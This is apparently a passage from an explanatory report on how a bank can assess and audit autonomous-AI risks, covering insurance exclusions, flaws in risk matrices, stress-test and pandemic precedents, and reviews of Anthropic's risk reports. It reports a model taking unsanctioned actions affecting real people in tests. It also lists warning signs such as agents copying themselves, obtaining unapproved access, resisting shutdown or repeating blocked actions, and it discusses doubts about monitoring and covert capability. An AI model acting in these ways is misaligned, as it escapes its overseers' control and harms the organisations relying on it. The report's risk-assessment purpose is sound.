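Insurers may pay for a contained incident but try to avoid covering a common-model incident. They can't pool the risk of a common-model incident, so they would want to avoid covering it even if they thought it very unlikely. Their avoidance therefore doesn't show that they think it is likely.

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI and covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and describes how it is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording in the US, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, is for general liability policies. An insurer that adds it no longer pays when generative AI leads to someone being hurt, to damaged property, or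 to harms such as libel. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

It is less clear how much protection clients have lost. Some insurers, such as AIG, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said they had no plans to do so. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon but thought it too early to say how broad they would be. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. The chief executive of Marsh, another large broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion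 and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Form CG 40 47 would matter little on the Friday evening, because money sent to the wrong account is neither an injury nor property damage. The bank should look instead at its crime, cyber and professional liability policies. CSIS reports that in July ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents. CSIS also relays advice to check how a policy defines "user", because a policy that limits the word to employees and contractors may not pay for what an agent does.

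Specialist AI insurance exists, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. A €50 million policy would cover the median contained incident in full, but only about 4% of the €1.3 billion loss, and it equals 0.25% of the bank's equity. Basel II let banks reduce their operational risk capital by up to 20% for insurance, but a policy of this size would justify a far smaller reduction here.

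The supplier is unlikely to cover the rest. CSIS found that AI developers' contracts typically cap their liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the invented bank pays €30 million a year for its agents, it could recover at most €30 million from the supplier, equal to half an hour of losses. Kelliher and colleagues recommend estimating the full loss first and subtracting recoveries afterwards, so that nobody assumes a payment above the policy or contract limit.

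Governments have helped cover risks that insurers couldn't pool. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain created a pool for terrorism in 1993. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI. Such a scheme could pay some of the losses after a common-model incident if officials agreed to count thousands of scattered failures as one event. No government could insure against an irrecoverable loss of control.

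### How a risk matrix ranks the events

Many registers reduce these estimates to two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact, and multiply them. A grid of the possible results, usually coloured from green to red, is called a risk matrix. Suppose the invented bank uses these scales:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rarer than once in 1,000 years | Below €100,000 |
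| 2 | Once in 100 to 1,000 years | €100,000 to €1 million |
| 3 | Once in 10 to 100 years | €1 million to €10 million |
| 4 | Once in 1 to 10 years | €10 million to €100 million |
| 5 | More than once a year | Above €100 million |

The common-model incident that ruins the bank scores 1 × 5 = 5. An error that sends duplicate payments once every two years, at €4 million each time, scores 4 × 3 = 12, so it ranks well above the common-model incident. Yet the duplicate payments cost an average of €2 million a year, while the common-model incident costs an average of €10 million. The ranking is therefore wrong on average annual cost alone, and the common-model incident is also the only one of the two that could close the bank.

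In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that this is a general fault of risk matrices, which can rate the smaller of two risks higher. He found that when the rarest events are also the most severe, as is usual with catastrophes, a matrix can do worse than ranking them at random. A matrix also groups very different risks together. The top impact score above covers both a €150 million loss and a €20 billion one, and the bottom likelihood score covers both once in 2,000 years and once in a million years. The scores also depend on judgements that the matrix doesn't show. The contained incident, at once in 10 years, lies on the border between two likelihood scores, so its rating is 12 or 16 depending on who fills in the form.

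People defend matrices mostly on practical grounds. A large bank may have hundreds of risks, and its directors can read a coloured grid in a minute. Filling one in makes managers discuss risks they might otherwise ignore. Ranking by expected loss also isn't obviously better than ranking by score if nobody knows whether an event comes once in 200 years or once in 20,000. Cox advised people to use matrices cautiously and to explain the judgements behind them.

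That defence is reasonable for everyday risks, where a wrong ranking costs a little money and next year's losses will correct it. It is weak for loss of control, where the correction comes too late. Some of the ranking error is also easy to avoid by adding the scores instead of multiplying them. Each step on the bank's scales is roughly a factor of ten, so the sum follows expected loss much better than the product does. If the impact scale continued to 6 (€1 billion to €10 billion) and 7 (€10 billion to €100 billion), the common-model incident would score 1 + 7 = 8 and the duplicate payments 4 + 3 = 7, which is the right order.

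Even with better arithmetic, an entry's rank still depends on its likelihood score. The bank should therefore add a separate yes-or-no field for whether the event could destroy the bank or severely harm others. Any entry marked "yes" would go to the board regardless of its score.

### Three draft entries

The entries below can go in the bank's existing operational risk category, which is the preferred approach under the OCC framework. Each has an owner, triggers for the owner to act, and actions the bank would take regardless of likelihood.

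| | Contained incident | Common-model incident | Irrecoverable loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Head of payments | Chief operating officer | Chief risk officer, reporting to the board |
| **Likelihood** | Once in 10 years, to be revised after each drill | Estimates from once in 20 to once in 10,000 years; about once in 2,000 for the version that ruins the bank | No reliable estimate. Published forecasts imply 1 in 350 to 1 in 64,000 a year |
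| **Impact** | Median €50 million; 1 in 20 incidents costs over €500 million | From €600 million to the entire equity of €20 billion, plus losses to others | The bank fails, and most of the harm falls on others |
| **Could destroy the bank or severely harm others?** | No, if the total payment cap works | Yes | Yes |
| **Triggers** | Agents' total payments reach twice the normal level for that hour; a drill takes over 15 minutes to stop them; an agent repeats an action that a control has blocked | The supplier withdraws a version or reports a serious fault; another bank suspends the same model; all four units come to depend on it for critical work | An agent copies itself or obtains access that nobody approved; evaluators find that a model the bank uses can resist shutdown; the supplier says that it can no longer monitor the model reliably |
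| **Actions** | Cap what all agents together can pay in an hour; run the manual stop on a system that they can't reach; update 50 agents at a time | Keep a second way to make critical payments without the model; practise using it; reserve named staff for each unit; obtain the right to delay the supplier's updates | Bar agents from changing their own limits or creating accounts; report near misses to the supplier and supervisor; name the people who can switch off all 2,000 agents on a credible warning |

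The owner of the common-model incident has to have authority over all four units, since the head of payments, for example, has no power over lending or software. For irrecoverable loss of control, the chief risk officer owns only the bank's small contribution to the risk, but still has to decide whether to keep using a model after a worrying evaluation, because the units that rely on it will have reasons to delay.

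The bank needs to agree on a response to each trigger beforehand. If agents' payments reach twice the normal level, the system could pause all agent payments until a manager restarts them. Managers deciding in the moment might delay, because stopping payments would certainly disrupt business, while continuing might cause no loss. An automatic pause will produce false alarms, and staff will start to ignore or disable it if it happens every week. To limit false alarms, the bank can set the level using its records of ordinary busy days, such as paydays. It has plenty of data on those days, but not on how often the event itself happens.

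Some of the actions cost money every year, and the owner has to defend that spending without a reliable probability of the incident. Others are nearly free. Preventing an agent from editing its own spending limit takes a few days of work, and the bank would want that rule anyway to guard against ordinary software errors and hacked accounts. The second way of making payments is much more expensive, so the board would have to judge whether the incident would happen often enough for the spending to pay for itself.

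## Checking whether the process has dismissed the risk

The invented bank's register now has three entries, and an internal auditor has to decide whether the low estimates are justified. A bank dismisses a risk when it treats it as negligible without giving a reason that somebody else could check. It can do this with every field filled in, so the auditor can't rely on complete paperwork. The auditor can get some idea of what to look for from how firms handled earlier unfamiliar risks.

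### Banks' stress tests before 2008

Most large banks ran stress tests before the financial crisis. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), banks' "severe" scenarios typically implied losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. If the invented bank earns €2 billion a year, such a scenario would cost it at most €500 million, or 2.5% of its equity.

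Banks built many of these scenarios from past events, so the scenarios revealed little about new products such as securities backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). Units also tested their risks separately. At some banks, the retail lenders were cutting back on subprime mortgages while the traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans, and no firm-wide test brought the two groups together. When risk managers proposed extreme scenarios, boards and senior managers often called them implausible.

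The Bank of England's director for financial stability gave a blunter account in *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009). British rules required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year shock. In 2007, the largest fall in GDP in the previous 25 years was 1.4%, but in records going back to 1857 the average 1-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. A bank could therefore follow the rule while testing a recession less than half as deep as the longer record implied. In 2009 British GDP fell by more than 4%.

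Haldane also recalled a seminar before the crisis at which officials asked bankers why their stress tests were so modest. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe one, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The same reasoning would apply to a common-model incident, because a government could hardly let forty banks fail in one weekend.

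When the authorities later asked banks to run a common scenario, some said it would take months. As a similar quick check, the auditor can ask how long the invented bank needs to rerun its AI scenario with a different number of agents. If it needs months, its managers are probably not using the scenario to make decisions.

Both accounts come from supervisors whose rules had failed to prevent the crisis, so they had some reason to emphasize the banks' mistakes. But Haldane admitted that officials had been as likely as the banks to forget what a bad year looked like.

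### Pandemics before 2020

Health experts had been warning of a pandemic for years before 2020. Yet of 2,427 annual reports that US companies outside healthcare filed in 2018, only 509 (21%) used any pandemic-related term in the risk factors section. Across industries, the correlation between mentioning the risk and share returns in the crash of February and March 2020 was slightly positive, at 0.137. It should have been strongly negative if companies had understood their own exposure, because those with the most to lose would have mentioned the risk more often. Fewer than 6% of oil companies mentioned it, and oil shares fell by almost 60%, though partly because of a price war between Saudi Arabia and Russia.

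Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure*, found that 99.6% of 3,644 listed US companies mentioned the pandemic in filings between January and May 2020, once it had started. Much of this was boilerplate. The most common form of disclosure, at 59%, was a disclaimer attached to forward-looking statements. A bank that added a paragraph about autonomous AI to its register in autumn 2026 may also have added only boilerplate.

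The British government had gone much further than most companies. Its 2017 public risk register listed pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and, separately, new infectious diseases, with up to 100. Covid-19 belonged to the second category, and by the end of 2023 it had been involved in more than 235,000 deaths in the UK, according to *Government failed public by preparing for wrong pandemic* (Thomas, 2024). The register included the right risk, but its upper estimate of deaths was too low by a factor of more than 2,000.

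The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and blamed groupthink among other things. Planners had relied too heavily on one scenario, influenza, and had concentrated on coping with the disease instead of preventing its spread. The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess a wider range.

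A single worst-case scenario covers only milder versions of the same event, though it seems to cover everything less severe. For example, a bank whose only AI scenario is a supplier outage has no plan for agents that keep running.

### How firms learned to assess cyber risk

Cyber risk was once unfamiliar too, but that changed over about twenty years. By 2020, cybersecurity and data privacy were the fourth most common risk factor in company filings, according to Intelligize's *COVID-19 Drives 600% Increase in Disease-Related Risk Factors*. Many firms now also rehearse for attacks, estimate losses and buy insurance.

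- **Rules on disclosure** came early. In 2003 California began to require firms to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, and other states followed. Since 2023 the US securities regulator has given listed companies four business days to report a cyber incident once they decide it is material.
- **Data** followed from those rules, because firms could no longer keep so many breaches to themselves. Insurers and researchers could start counting.
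- **Losses** became too large to ignore. In 2016 thieves tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide by the US government's estimate.
- **Insurance** added pressure of its own, since insurers began to refuse firms that lacked basic protections or to charge them more.

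Supervisors also stopped relying on what banks told them. In 2014 the Bank of England launched a scheme in which hired hackers attack banks' live systems.

These causes are hard to separate because each strengthened the others. Data from many small losses probably mattered most, since firms could check their estimates against them every year. Contained AI incidents could provide similar data if firms had to report them, along with near misses. Governments can introduce such a rule before a disaster, which makes it a more attractive starting point than waiting for AI's equivalent of NotPetya.

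Cyber risk is a less encouraging precedent for incidents that affect many firms because they use the same AI model. NotPetya reached many firms through one supplier's update, and insurers responded partly by withdrawing cover. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. Firms have learned to assess a breach at one company much better than an attack that hits thousands at once.

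### Scenarios that were too severe

Governments and companies have also prepared for much more harm than occurred. In July 2009 the British government told the health service to plan for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu. It cut that figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the final count was 457. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less to prepare. Some engineers still argue that the repairs prevented a disaster, which is hard to rule out.

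It is difficult to prove that a scenario was too severe. A loss that exceeds the worst case clearly shows that the scenario was too mild, but a smaller loss could mean either that the scenario was too severe or that it was a sound description of an event that comes once in 100 years. The swine flu figure of 65,000 deaths was a planning limit, so the low death toll doesn't by itself show that the figure was unreasonable in July.

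The cases of understatement have a different problem. People remember them because the disasters happened. Suppose firms had ignored 100 unfamiliar risks, each with a 1% chance of happening within a decade. On average one would happen, and a history of that one would make the firms look as if they had misjudged the risk, even if they had judged all 100 correctly. The financial crisis and Covid-19 therefore can't show how often firms wrongly dismiss a risk, and they aren't evidence about whether loss of control is likely.

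An organisation can follow a recognised procedure and still produce a scenario that is far too mild. This can happen, for example, when analysts take their data from a calm period, when managers reject a scenario as implausible without giving a probability, or when an entry names the right event but assigns it a tiny loss. An auditor can check for all of these without knowing whether the event will ever happen.

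### Different anchors and planted figures

The auditor can also experiment on the process, first by varying something that shouldn't affect the estimate. For example, the auditor could split ten experts at random into two panels. Before the experts estimate how often a common-model incident would happen, the auditor would ask one panel whether it would happen more or less often than once in 20 years, and the other whether it would happen more or less often than once in 2,000 years.

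Suppose the panels' geometric means are once in 60 years and once in 1,200 years. The €1 million safeguard breaks even at once in 600 years, so whether the bank buys it would depend on the opening question. If the register records only a figure like the second panel's, the bank has dismissed the risk because of an anchor.

When estimates are as scattered as those from the first workshop, two panels of five could easily differ by a factor of five through luck, so a small gap means little. The auditor should therefore repeat the exercise with a familiar event, such as duplicate payments, to see whether the anchors move that estimate as much. Agreement between the panels isn't always reassuring either. If both say "once in a million years" and nobody can explain why, they may share the habit of ruling out the risk.

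A second experiment is to plant a wrong figure and see whether anyone objects. Murray and colleagues tried this on a small scale while checking the cyber estimates in their December 2025 paper on AI risk modelling. They replaced three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review the scenario.

| Step in the ransomware attack | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Expert's reaction |
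|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested about 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect confidential files | 90% | 25% | Wouldn't expect this step to be much of an obstacle |

The expert's view was closer to the original figure in all three cases, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the process worked as planned, at least for cyber risk. That is a lot to conclude from one expert, particularly one they had warned that the scenario might contain false figures. They published his comments on the three altered steps but not on the other nine, so he may have found the genuine figures a little high as well. A reviewer who objected to half of all figures at random would catch all three altered ones one time in eight. His comment on administrator rights was also so mild that a busy team might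 have left the 90% in place.

The invented bank could run a harder version. Its step-by-step calculation for a contained incident assumes that staff take more than two hours to stop the agents in 40% of the cases that get that far. Lowering the 40% to 4% changes the result from once in 83 years to once in 833, and raising it to 80% changes the result to about once in 42. The auditor gives the 4% version to half of the managers who approve the entry and the 80% version to the other half. If they challenge the 80% but accept the 4%, they are checking only for inconveniently high estimates, which is a clear sign that the process is dismissing the risk. For irrecoverable loss of control, the auditor could replace "1 in 64,000" with "1 in 64 million" and see whether anybody notices.

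Planting errors in a live register is risky, so the auditor should keep a sealed copy of the real figures and restore them before the board sees anything. Managers should also know that such tests happen occasionally, but not when. Otherwise the damage to trust at the bank may outweigh the improvement in accuracy.

### Horizons, combining rules and outside forecasts

Some changes to a question should change the answer by a predictable amount. The auditor asks half the experts for the chance of a common-model incident in the next year, and the other half for the chance in the next ten. If the first group says 0.2% and the risk is constant, the second group should say about 2%. If both groups say 0.2%, they are probably using the number to mean "very unlikely". An expert may have a good reason to think the risk will shrink after the first year, but should be able to explain that reason.

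The auditor can then recombine the experts' original estimates under each of the four rules. Only averaging the return periods put the common-model incident past the bank's cut-off, so using that rule only for AI would be a sign of dismissal. If the bank has kept only one agreed figure, the auditor can't run this test and should ask why the bank didn't keep the original estimates.

A bank that puts the probability of irrecoverable loss of control at 1 in 10 million a year needs to explain why it is more confident than even the sceptical forecasters that it won't happen. Quoting only the sceptics is the same mistake, though the resulting figure is easier to defend. The forecasters could all be wrong, or the bank could be estimating something narrower than they did, and it can use a different figure for either reason if it writes the reason down.

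There are no comparable forecasts for contained incidents. The bank could compare its scenario with its competitors', but before 2008 this would have reassured almost everyone, because most banks' scenarios were mild.

### What would raise the entry

An entry's owner should be able to say what evidence would raise the estimate. "Nothing" is a bad answer, and "if it happened here" is nearly as bad because the scenario is meant to prepare the bank before that happens.

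The auditor can compare the June and November registers to check what people did as well as what they say. This check is possible because AI developers disclosed incidents between July and September 2026, and because of the UK AI Security Institute's case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

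A short calculation shows how far such news might move an estimate. Suppose that in June the bank gave a 10% chance to the view that its controls are weak, in which case a contained incident comes once in 10 years. It gave 90% to the view that they are strong, in which case one comes once in 1,000 years. The combined frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109, or about once in 92 years

If the bank thinks the news was five times as likely in a world where controls like its own are weak, the odds of weak controls rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. The frequency rises to about once in 28 years.

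The bank might reasonably decide that the incidents were equally likely whether its own risk is high or low, because its payment agents don't take part in hacking exercises. In that case the estimate should stay the same, and the register should record that somebody considered the incidents and why they didn't change it. One sign of dismissal is an unchanged estimate with no such note. Another is a new excuse for every incident, such as a configuration mistake for one and the testing partner's fault for the next, so that no incident could count as evidence.

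Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. A bank that buys agents from either company would have trouble defending a failure to at least reopen its register entry.

The owner should also be able to name evidence that would lower the estimate, such as a year of unannounced drills in which staff always stopped the agents within ten minutes. An estimate that nothing could lower is no more responsive to evidence than one that nothing could raise. The swine flu planners did lower theirs, cutting their worst case twice in about three months as evidence came in.

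### An outside review of a low estimate

Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, and outsiders have reviewed some of them. These reviews are probably the closest real example of an independent check on a low estimate for loss of control. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

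The entry did go up, but the assessment covered the period to 15 July, before Anthropic disclosed its first incidents. The increase is therefore poor evidence of how the company responded to them. Anthropic also thought the evidence could still have supported "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its "low" risk rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that undetected, severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely. Its limitations section lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Someone who disagrees with the rating can therefore say which claim is wrong.

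In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) leaned towards agreeing that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

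How long a low risk estimate stays valid depends on why the risk is low. If the models can't yet do much harm, the estimate will become outdated as they improve, which is happening quickly, whereas an estimate based on strong safeguards could still hold after several new models. The invented bank's auditor should likewise ask why an incident was contained, because if the estimate depends on low payment limits, it will be out of date as soon as somebody raises them.

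METR has also reviewed a different part of Anthropic's assessments, which covers the risks of AI automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier "very low" conclusion wasn't adequately supported. In November, with much more access to internal data, it agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The equivalent for a bank would be a reviewer who agrees with the likelihood in the risk register but finds that one of the triggers may already have been met without anyone noticing.

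These reviews are a limited check. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, though it made no redactions. When a company holds a veto, readers can't learn much from the absence of a critical review. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

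The point about authority is hard to answer. The record on independence is more mixed, since METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Preparing for an outsider can also be useful in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found the incident its first search had missed.

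A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Neither the invented bank's auditor nor even a fully independent reviewer would have an accepted standard to apply.

### Telling a reasoned low estimate from dismissal

Suppose two banks both enter "once in 5,000 years" for a common-model incident. The first notes that only a tenth of its payments depend on the shared model, that it switched to a second supplier for a day in March without trouble, and that it can delay any update by two weeks. Its figure no longer applies if more than a quarter of its payments come to depend on the model. The second bank writes that its risk committee considered the scenario implausible.

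The first bank could still be badly wrong. The second supplier may have built its product on the same model, or the test in March may have been too short to reveal a problem. But the bank has said in advance when it will reconsider, and an outsider can check for either problem, whereas the second bank has given nobody anything to check.

A bank has also dismissed the risk if it enters a high figure, such as "once in 20 years", and then leaves its payment limits, staffing and supplier contract unchanged.
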